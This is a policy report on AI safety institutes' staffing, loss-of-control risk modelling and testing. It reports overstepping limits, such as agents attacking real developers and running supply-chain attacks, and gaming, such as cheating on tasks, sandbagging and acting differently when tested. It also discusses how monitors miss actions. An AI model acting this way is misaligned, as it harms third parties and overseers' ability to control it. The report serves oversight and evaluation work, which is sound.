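Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The unit could take over some of AISI's urgent work, but it will need people who understand agents and intrusions. Unless the two agree on secondments or joint posts, they could hire each other's staff.

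US CAISI has much less money. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. He cited the "loss of control at OpenAI" after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The center's June 2025 remit did not name loss of control, but his remark is a sign that its funding may come to depend on the subject.

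The center has also lacked stable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The acting director, Arvind Raman, also directs NIST, the center's parent agency, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

### Movement between institutes and developers

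Institutes need people who have worked at AI companies, because few others know how developers train models and supervise them internally. Leung previously led a team at OpenAI, and other members of AISI's leadership in June had led teams there or at Google DeepMind. The Misuse Red Team tells applicants they will work with former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

Kratsios wants US CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", short periods of public service before they return to other work. This is a realistic response to the pay gap, because more people will accept a lower salary for two years than for a career. But staff would leave just as they became most useful, and many would be testing models from companies they hoped to join.

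A case outside AISI shows how such conflicts arise. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter from Chi Onwurah, the committee chair, about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. Clifford had taken what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah saw a "clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards protected commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

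Her questions matter more for a loss-of-control team. Its staff might know how one company's monitoring failed, which a competitor would value and an attacker could exploit. They also make judgements that are hard to check. A tester who hopes to work for an AI developer might describe an agent's odd behaviour as a software fault without being consciously dishonest.

An institute should require staff to declare any shares in AI companies and keep those who hold them out of decisions about those companies. It should also keep recent employees of a developer out of decisions about that developer, though they could still explain its systems to colleagues. Staff should report job talks with a company as soon as they begin, and lose access to its models until the talks end. A long ban on joining developers after leaving the institute would protect more secrets but put off many good applicants.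 Moving staff off sensitive work for a few months before they leave is probably a better compromise.

### An illustrative six-person team

Suppose a small institute can afford six people for loss of control and already has a misuse team. This example is hypothetical. The six could be:

- a lead with experience of both research and government
- a risk modeller
- an alignment researcher
- a control researcher
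- a research engineer
- an analyst who studies how organisations use automated systems

A six-person team with one member at Level 7, two at Level 6, two at Level 5 and one at Level 4 would earn about £715,000 at the midpoints of AISI's late-November salary ranges. Pension contributions would add about £117,000, bringing the total to £832,000 before payroll taxes, offices and computing. That is about 1.3% of AISI's June budget, so a small institute will probably find recruiting staff harder than paying them.

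The team's time is more limited. Six people working 220 days a year have 1,320 working days in total. If all six spent two weeks testing each of 12 major models, testing would take 720 days, more than half the total. If only two people tested each model, it would take 240 days, or 18%. Most of the work on risk models, internal deployment and passive loss of control depends on freeing those 480 days.

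| Work | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models and the interpretation of test results | The team | Ministers will rely on these judgements, so the institute must be able to defend them |
| Questions to developers about internal deployment | The team | The answers are sensitive, and developers need a consistent contact |
| Briefings for ministers | The team | A contractor can't answer for the institute |
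| Practice networks and the analysis of intrusion logs | Borrow from the misuse team | Cyber specialists already have the equipment and skills |
| Tools for attacking safeguards | Borrow from the misuse team | Many of the same methods can expose weak monitoring |
| New methods for detecting sandbagging | Commission | Outside researchers can develop them on open-weight models |
| Field studies of overreliance on AI | Commission | Social scientists know how to do them, and they need no secret models |

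The institute should write down how many days of staff time the misuse team will lend to loss-of-control work, because urgent cyber cases will otherwise take priority. It can also save time by using free testing software, such as AISI's open-source Inspect, and adding only the tests the software lacks.

One of the six people must supervise each commissioned project and understand it well enough to reject a poor result. The contract should give the institute the code and data as well as a written report.

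### Signs of trouble

Vacancy counts are hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours' *UK Government, AI Security Institute*, a jobs page, listed six open roles at AISI in June 2026, while AISI's own careers page showed no open technical roles in late November, a month after the Budget. The institute may have filled its posts or been waiting for the new money. A better measure is how long each essential post has been empty and what work has stopped as a result. If the only engineer in the six-person team left, nobody could run the next round of tests.

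Some departures to developers are healthy, particularly if people also move the other way. Departures are more worrying when several people leave for the same company, or when a team loses everyone who has handled unreleased models. Managers should ask leavers whether they left because of pay, slow vetting or lack of access, since each needs a different remedy. Conflicts of interest have become a serious problem if they exclude so many staff from work on one developer's models that nobody experienced is left to test them.

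A team can also be fully staffed with excellent researchers and still have nobody who can brief a minister. Often the first sign is that officials stop asking the team questions, or ask the misuse team instead. The lead should take a different colleague to each briefing, so that at least two other people can explain a result, how uncertain it is and what the minister needs to decide.

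## Building risk models

A loss-of-control team can't test everything, but a risk model helps its testers concentrate on the steps that matter most. It also helps officials see where a restriction would break the chain of events.

### The team's tasks at AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) described four kinds of project when it recruited its risk-modelling team in early 2026. The first is to model specific scenarios in detail, including their causes, their main assumptions and how plausible they are for present and future systems. AISI's examples were a long cyberattack by an agent, and a case of deceptive alignment during internal deployment, in which a model behaves well under observation but has a different aim. The second is to turn these risk models into specifications for AISI's red teams and evaluation teams, choosing the tests that would reveal most about whether a route to harm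 is viable. The third is to assess which routes remain plausible after mitigations such as monitoring, containment and controls on computing power. The fourth is to work with national security officials to develop and implement interventions.

The work with officials is a good reason for a government to have its own risk modellers. AISI wanted the team to focus on measures that the UK government is well placed to take. If risk modellers found that an agent on a defence network was dangerous mainly because of one permission, an academic could publish the finding, but AISI could ask the network's operators to remove the permission.

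Outsiders can't yet judge how well the team is doing, because as of 26 October 2026 no post on the AI Security Institute's blog carried the team's name. The closest post in subject was a May report, filed under Model Transparency, on how robust today's oversight of AI is and how it could degrade. Because the team draws on the knowledge of security agencies, it may well have written risk models that it cannot publish. But risk models improve when other people challenge their assumptions, so the institute should publish the structure of at least one, without the sensitive details.

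### From a scenario to a list of steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a six-step method that they have tested in depth only on cyberattacks but believe would also suit loss of control. Adapted to loss of control, the work runs in this order:

1. Choose a scenario.
2. Write its causal steps.
3. State the assumptions.
4. Attach evidence to each step.
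5. Find the step where new evidence would change the conclusion most.
6. Reassess the whole chain after any mitigation.

Choosing a scenario is easier in cybersecurity than in loss of control. Murray and colleagues combined existing lists of attackers, targets and types of attack into 560 possible scenarios, then discarded those that history or common sense made unlikely. Loss of control has no such lists. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that loss of control has no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of cyberattackers' techniques. An institute could start from the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected, or from Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026), which traces routes to loss of control from companies' existing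 use of AI to automate their own research.

A good first scenario involves a system that somebody already runs or soon will, and a decision that depends on the result of the analysis. "An unreleased agent does lasting damage to the company network it maintains" is specific enough to model, unlike "a superintelligence takes over the world."

Staff write the steps by working backwards from the harm. Murray and colleagues split each step until an expert could estimate it, left out anything the harm did not require, and took care not to count the same failure twice. Splitting steps further makes the questions easier to answer, but each expert may then picture a different mechanism, and their combined answers may describe something that couldn't happen. Experts at the workshop also doubted that complex models were worthwhile with so little data.

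A simple chain runs in one direction, so it leaves out feedback loops, which matter particularly for loss of control. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by someone who did this modelling at AISI in 2024, borrows its title and approach from a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The essay argues that disasters never have a single root cause, and that loss of control is usually a process that feeds on itself. An overseer has to notice what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act, and an AI system can weaken each of these abilities. For example, a company that automates its research has fewer people who might notice or report a problem, so the next problem is more likely to go unnoticed.

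AISI used one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point for some of its modelling. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies her methods without probabilities, using tables that link a hazard to the control action that failed and the reason for the failure. A team could sensibly draw the control loops first, then pick out a chain short enough to estimate.

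Each step also rests on assumptions. The step "the monitoring misses it", for example, assumes a particular monitor reading particular logs in a particular month. Staff should record the period, the system, its permissions and what would make each assumption false. Jackson and colleagues complain that most current risk models are snapshots, even though attackers and defenders keep adapting. Agents and the companies that supervise them keep adapting too, so a risk model should carry an expiry date.

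### Evidence for each step

Jackson and colleagues sort the available evidence into experiments, records of past events and expert judgement. They treat benchmark scores mainly as evidence of capability.

Nobody can safely observe real loss of control, so experiments have to rely on substitutes. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a test of whether a score could predict failures that researchers staged in contained environments. Examples include a model with a hidden objective and several systems that together get round a constraint. A score that predicts staged failures well may still predict real ones badly, so modellers should use a wide range for any estimate based on it.

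*The Missing Boundary* (2026) is more useful for showing how one step affects another. The researchers ran five models through 1,200 trials in six areas of work, varying the pressure on the agent to reach its goal, whether its constraints had degraded, and whether it had an unsafe action available. Loss of control never occurred without an unsafe action, which is almost true by definition. The more informative finding is that degraded constraints and an available unsafe action together led to loss of control, while neither had the same effect alone. Extra pressure made only a modest difference, which varied between models. Experts estimating the effect of weak constraints therefore need to know whether the agent has an unsafe action available.

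Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, experts make estimates alone, discuss them and then estimate again. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of knowledge. To save time, the researchers also had language models play the experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this could be circular, because AI models are being used to assess AI models. The danger is greatest for loss of control, where a misaligned model might be estimating the risk from misaligned models.

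*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using Bayesian statistics to start from an expert's estimate and revise it as results come in.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company uses an unreleased agent to maintain its internal software for a year, and an institute wants to know how likely the agent is to cause serious damage that staff can't stop or reverse. The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

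1. The agent pursues an aim that conflicts with its instructions: 0.1.
2. If so, it has the ability and the permissions to cause serious damage: 0.5.
3. If so, the company's monitoring misses what it is doing: 0.3.
4. If so, staff find out too late to stop or reverse the damage: 0.2.

After the first, each number is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of that step once all the earlier ones have happened. To get the chance of the whole chain, the institute multiplies them:

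0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.003

Multiplying the experts' estimates for the four steps gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. If every estimate were twice as high, the total would be 0.2 × 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.048, sixteen times as much. If every estimate were half as high, the total would be about 0.0002. Getting every step right to within a factor of two would be impressive on this subject, but the highest possible total would still be 256 times the lowest.

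Suppose the institute would ask the company to restrict the agent if the risk were above 0.005. The estimate of 0.003 is below that threshold, but the institute needs to know which new evidence could move it above. That depends on how uncertain each probability is, not on its size, because doubling any one of them doubles the total.

| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range | Total across that range |
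|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting aim | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.0003 to 0.015 |
| Ability and permissions | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.0024 to 0.0036 |
| Monitoring misses it | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.001 to 0.006 |
| Too late to reverse | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.0015 to 0.006 |

More evidence about ability and permissions alone would not change the decision, since the total stays below 0.005 across the whole range. The conflicting aim is the most uncertain step, but a few weeks of testing might barely reduce the uncertainty, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Monitoring is probably the best subject for a short test, because a red team can stage harmful actions and count how many the monitor misses. The test specification would name the actions, the monitor, the number of attempts and the result that would change the institute's advice.

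Suppose the experts' estimate of 0.3 for the monitor's miss rate deserves as much weight as three misses in ten real attempts. If the red team then stages 50 more attempts and the monitor misses five, the combined miss rate is eight in 60, or about 0.13, and the total falls to about 0.0013. This is only right if the staged actions are as hard to spot as a misaligned agent's would be.

### When one cause affects several steps

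Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a risk model works only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Experts often give an overall average for each step instead, and multiplying those averages treats the steps as independent.

In the example, monitoring and recovery both depend on the company's activity logs. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the logs are poor. With poor logs, the monitoring misses the agent's actions 90% of the time, and staff are too late 80% of the time. With good logs, the figures are 15% and 5%. The overall averages are still 0.3 and 0.2, so the experts' estimates look correct. But if the monitoring has missed something, poor logs are the likely reason, and they will probably delay the staff too. The probability that staff are too late is then 0.5, and the total is 0.0075, which is two and a half times the original estimate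 and above the institute's line.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, an assumption that is "rarely justified", partly because an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack tends to be good at the others. Checking for such links gets harder as a risk model grows, because five inputs make ten pairs and ten make 45. This is another reason to keep the chain short.

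Murray and colleagues propose adding the shared cause to the model as a separate item. They give special attention to one such cause, the possibility that tests may understate what AI systems can do, either because the testers made too little effort or because the system was sandbagging. Every estimate based on those tests would then be too low. The researchers expect this possibility to outweigh every other input once modellers include it.

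### Reassessing after a mitigation

In the original chain, a better monitor that cut missed actions from 0.3 to 0.15 would halve the total to 0.0015. Halving any other step would do the same, so the company should pick whichever it can halve most cheaply and reliably. Removing a shared cause can reduce the total much more. If the company made sure its logs were good, the total would fall from 0.0075 to about 0.0004, a twentyfold reduction.

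People also react to safeguards. The company might trust its new monitor so much that it gives the agent far wider permissions. If that raised the probability of the second step from 0.5 to 1, the total would return to 0.003, cancelling the monitor's benefit. The team therefore has to re-estimate every step after any mitigation.

Researchers have begun to develop methods for building risk models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests trying to quantify how likely each of the most promising control strategies is to succeed. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, propose that defence and intelligence bodies start from mission-specific benchmarks and work back to the tools and permissions that most need limits. This approach would suit AISI's work with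 security officials, who know what a mission requires but may not know which permissions are dangerous.

### What cyber and biological models can draw on

Murray and colleagues model a cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Past attacks provide evidence for all four factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) explains how modellers first use threat intelligence, case studies and expert review to estimate the risk with little or no AI, and then estimate how much AI adds.

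Murray and colleagues also secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist for expert review, to check whether he was paying attention. He objected to all three. They tested only one person, but it's hard to imagine anyone passing a similar test on loss of control, because no one has the experience to recognise a wrong number.

Past attacks also show where attackers struggle. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks. Rodriguez and colleagues counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attacker's resources, then examined how much AI reduced the resources needed. Biological modellers have far fewer cases, but the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk so far. They also know that laboratory skill is a bottleneck. One analysis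 estimated how much more likely an epidemic would be if AI enabled more science undergraduates to make complex pathogens.

Loss-of-control modellers have no baseline without AI and no attackers to count. The closest substitute for the number of attackers is the number of deployments. If 1,000 companies used the agent in the example, an annual risk of 0.003 each would mean three serious cases a year on average. But the companies would all be running the same model, so a flaw in one copy would probably be in every copy, and there might be no cases for years and then hundreds at once.

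The advantage of misuse models may shrink. Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers start to use AI routinely, it will become harder to find out what attacks look like without it. Standard databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved.

### The dispute over the numbers

Many people would object that the probabilities in a loss-of-control model are guesses, and that multiplying guesses doesn't produce knowledge. Nobody can check such a model against past catastrophes, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for one would defeat the model's purpose. Even for cyberattacks, where the data are better, a commenter in the online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* guessed that asking experts directly about the overall risk would work better than estimating each step and combining the estimates. In the same discussion, a loss-of-control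 specialist called the subject "probably the most confusing and controversial" to think about.

The objection is valid for the total, because an official who heard that the risk was "0.3% a year" would reasonably assume that somebody had measured it.

But a risk model can guide testing even if nobody trusts its total. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different totals and still show that the same intervention would help most. In the example, suppose one expert puts the chance of a conflicting aim at 0.01 and another puts it at 0.5. Their totals are 0.0003 and 0.015, a fiftyfold difference. Both must still accept that the better monitor would halve the risk, and that a more precise estimate of the agent's permissions would not change the decision. The number they disagree about cancels out when they compare measures that act on the other steps.

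The company needs an estimate of the total risk to decide whether the monitor is worth £10 million and whether to run the agent at all. The ranking also depends on having the right steps, because a model that omits a route to harm will show no benefit from the measure that would block it. For this reason, the workshop discussion suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is good enough for deciding what to test next, but a company can't use it to prove that its system is below a legal limit.

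An institute should use risk models to plan its tests now, and treat any total risk estimate as a rough range. Having two groups model the same scenario separately would also help. If they rank the mitigations in the same order, the institute can act with more confidence. If they don't, the step that causes the disagreement is a good candidate for the next test.

Some methods avoid probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a five-level warning system from intelligence work. Level 0 means that nobody has observed any indicator of loss of control in research, testing or real use. It no longer applies, because models have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism in a laboratory study. Warning levels are easy to explain and don't imply precision, but they don't show which test to run next. They would be more useful as a prompt to revisit a risk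 model whenever a new indicator appears.

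## Testing frontier systems for loss of control

A risk model helps an institute choose which step to test, but staff still have to design a test that measures the right behaviour. An AI model can do well on tests of whether it helps criminals but badly on tests of what it does on its own and whether its overseers would notice. For example, it might refuse every request for help with a cyberattack but still break into a server nobody had mentioned because that was the quickest way to finish its task.

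### The main test designs

The table compares designs that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has used or planned.

| Test | What staff do | What they learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal requests | Ask a model for help with many crimes and grade its answers | How often it helps | Whether the help is any use |
| Comparison with internet search | Give some volunteers a model and others only the internet | How much the model adds | What skilled criminals could do with it |
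| Attack on safeguards | Try to get round refusals and filters | How much effort it takes | Who would make that effort |
| Cyber range | Have an agent attack a simulated network | How far it gets without help | Whether it would attack unprompted |
| Replication tasks | Test separately the skills a system needs to copy itself | Which skills it has | Whether it could combine them, and whether it would try |
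| Propensity test | Give a system a task and a chance to exceed its authority | How often it does so in that setting | How often it would elsewhere |
| Monitoring test | Stage harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches | How well the monitor handles those actions | Whether a misaligned system would behave the same way |

Some misuse tests also use agents, so they look like loss-of-control tests. Using AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, the AI Security Institute found that leading models were surprisingly compliant with malicious requests, even when nobody had tried to bypass their safeguards. AgentHarm measures compliance with malicious users, whereas propensity tests check whether an agent does things its user never asked for.

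AISI tests for dangerous capabilities by breaking a broad ability into smaller ones and building a test for each, often with mock websites and networks. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests for cyber skills. Automated tests are quick, but AISI found that they often understate the most a model can do. Specialists therefore also work with the model directly and record the least human help it needs to complete a task. Misuse staff can use that record to estimate how skilled a criminal would have to be, and loss-of-control staff can use it to see how close the model is to completing the task without human help.

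The attacker in a misuse test can also be someone other than the user. US CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent for this kind of attack in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center's staff found two security flaws and combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have given an outsider control of the computer systems the agent could reach during that session. A loss-of-control team would also want to know which systems those were, because a misaligned agent could reach them too.

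None of the designs in the table tests for passive loss of control. An institute could do that by planting known errors in the recommendations a system gives officials, then counting how many errors the officials correct when the system is new and again six months later.

### One cyber range for both teams

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. AISI did not deliberately include a way to break in. Each agent started without login details and was told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

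OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says that AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

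AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though a misuse team would notice how little the attack cost. It had also switched off the models' safeguards, which a criminal would have to get round. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff to respond, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

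For a loss-of-control team, the result suggests that an agent inside a company could gain access nobody had given it, at least on a network like this one. It is not evidence that the agent would try, because AISI had told the models to attack. The test also did not measure whether overseers would notice, since the range had none.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its safety planning. Its *Path to Astra* treats the model's cyber skill as a single capability that can lead to severe harm through either malicious users or the model's own unauthorised actions.

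Rereading the same logs with a different question can provide some evidence of propensity. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cyber skills sometimes tried to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and explains that a model cheated if it pursued its goal by doing something the task ruled out or did not cover. This definition covers everything from a forbidden shortcut inside a puzzle to an attack on a third party's server, so an institute that counts cheating should also grade how serious each case was.

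### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. Self-replication scores rose from under 5% to over 60%, but the tests covered only some of the capabilities a system would need to replicate itself. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from below 5% to more than 40%. Because these other skills improved over the same period, replication skills probably grew as part of a general improvement.

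A system that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks may have a much lower chance of replicating. Suppose replication took five steps and a system had a 60% chance of success at each, independent of the others. It would complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ = 0.078). With a 5% chance at each step, it would complete them about three times in ten million. On these invented assumptions, a twelvefold improvement at every step makes replication about 250,000 times more likely. A real system might do better, because it could retry failed steps. It might also never replicate because it always failed at one step, which an average across tasks would hide.

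AISI saw these capabilities only in tightly controlled experiments. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that none of the models tested showed spontaneous harmful behaviour. According to a summary by the website Nexairi Mentis, an AISI study of four models in April 2026 looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and confirmed none, though two of Anthropic's Claude models often refused to help with the research. Three months later, AISI accidentally found much more worrying behaviour.

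### The test that reached real people

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an exercise that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. Staff ran seven models a total of 122 times. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, but AISI had given them live internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity, to see the most the models could do.

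On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour. In the logs, they found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

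AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete their task, which was hard. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and none had broken out of its virtual machine. In some runs, a faulty prompt added to the difficulty by leading the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But other agents exceeded their authority even when they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

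Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%. The usual way to show the uncertainty in such a figure is a 95% confidence interval. The Wilson formula works well for small percentages:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 10/122, n is 122 and z is 1.96, which gives an interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%.

This calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If this dependence made the 122 runs only as informative as 40 independent ones (an invented figure), the interval would widen to about 3% to 21%.

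The models also differed widely, which the average does not show. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, and the other nine runs were of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

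These percentages are probably far higher than the rate in ordinary use, because AISI removed filters that ordinary users can't remove, set hacking tasks, and accidentally made some of them look impossible. The ordinary rate could still matter because people use agents so much. An agent that exceeded its authority once in a million tasks would do so ten times a day if people gave it ten million tasks a day.

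### Whether the agent knew

AISI could not initially tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes reasoning in which the agent judged that the website it was using was probably real, but still seems to have concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. If Mythos 5 really believed this, the incident would suggest poor judgement more than a willingness to harm people.

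AISI investigated this in a follow-up study published on 23 October. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, reports that staff gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The model agreed that the attack would be harmful when asked, but went ahead when allowed to continue. The attack rate did not fall when staff edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 sometimes mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse. AISI called this "motivated reasoning" because the errors always allowed the model to carry on.

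This makes an honest misunderstanding a much less likely explanation. It also means testers can't rely on asking a model whether it would do something harmful, because Mythos 5's answers did not match its actions.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) summarises Anthropic's own study, in which researchers replayed the run from one point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, while the rates for three other models ranged from 0% to 13%. The 83% is much higher than the model's 20.9% in the original exercise partly because every replay started well into a run that had gone wrong. Replays are a fair way to compare how models act in the same situation, but they don't show how often each model would get into it. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, and an outside monitoring test could check that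 claim.

### The September simulation

In September 2026, AISI reported on a test of similar behaviour that involved no real targets. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI placed models in a simulated environment with no internet connection and gave them a summary of earlier failed attempts at a cyber task. The environment included third-party software outside the scope of the task. Staff counted how often a model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach those who rely on it.

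Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model carried one through to the end. The rate was 29.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of the behaviour.

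GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is a good sign because it gives an overseer a chance to say no, but the vague reply makes the result harder to interpret. AISI could rerun the test with a plain refusal, and any attack that followed would be much stronger evidence of misalignment.

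OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. Its *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and refers to a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Both findings could be right, because a model might behave better on everyday coding and worse on a hacking task at which earlier attempts had failed. Hearing only one finding would mislead a minister, so an institute should always name the setting when it says that a model is better or worse behaved.

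### An institute's duty to contain its tests

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote of the July incident that a government institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. AISI accepts that its design choices helped make the behaviour possible. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

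An earlier warning came in April 2026, when AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, had worked out which organisation was testing it and inferred a staff member's identity. That agent attacked nobody, but it learned much more about its surroundings than the staff intended, despite their countermeasures.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, three days before the alert. Nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself, so the actions went unnoticed until AISI's general security monitoring picked them up. The NCSC later said that detection after the fact "will not be enough" and called for real-time oversight.

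AISI has promised to use monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and to check that each task has a permitted solution. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. AISI also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, and said it would work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

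Zero Energy ran with the internet off, so the most important lesson seems to have been learned. But the set-up error in that range and the faulty prompts in July show that careful staff make mistakes in complicated tests. Containment should therefore work even when the test has errors. An institute should require approval from someone outside the testing team for any live connection, limit the connection to named destinations, and have a person on duty who can stop the run. It should also explicitly tell agents not to contact real people, but never rely on them to obey.

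Tighter containment makes tests somewhat less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet. AISI's September simulation was a reasonable compromise, since it gave the models imitation targets to attack. An institute that asks companies how they restrict their agents also needs to be able to explain how it restricts its own.

### How results can mislead

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it expects somebody to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. AISI called this the main limitation of its September results. Testers can't adjust the scores to correct for it, because they don't know whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse. They can vary how realistic the test looks and see whether the behaviour changes, as AISI did when it told Mythos 5 that its target was real.

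Zero Energy was also unrealistic in other ways. It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most companies have. Extended use is even harder to simulate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it used the model more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only during later, monitored use. A two-week test before release could easily miss the same kind of problem.

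Testers can easily mistake a lack of capability for good behaviour. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in the September simulation, which could mean that it didn't try or that it tried and failed. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs, and one succeeds in three-quarters of its attempts while the other always fails. Their completion rates would be 30% and zero, although they were equally likely to attempt an attack. An institute should therefore publish attempts and completions separately. A low score can also result from limits on computing power. AISI has found that agents' measured capability changes when testers let them use more, and it describes the Zero Energy results as a minimum.

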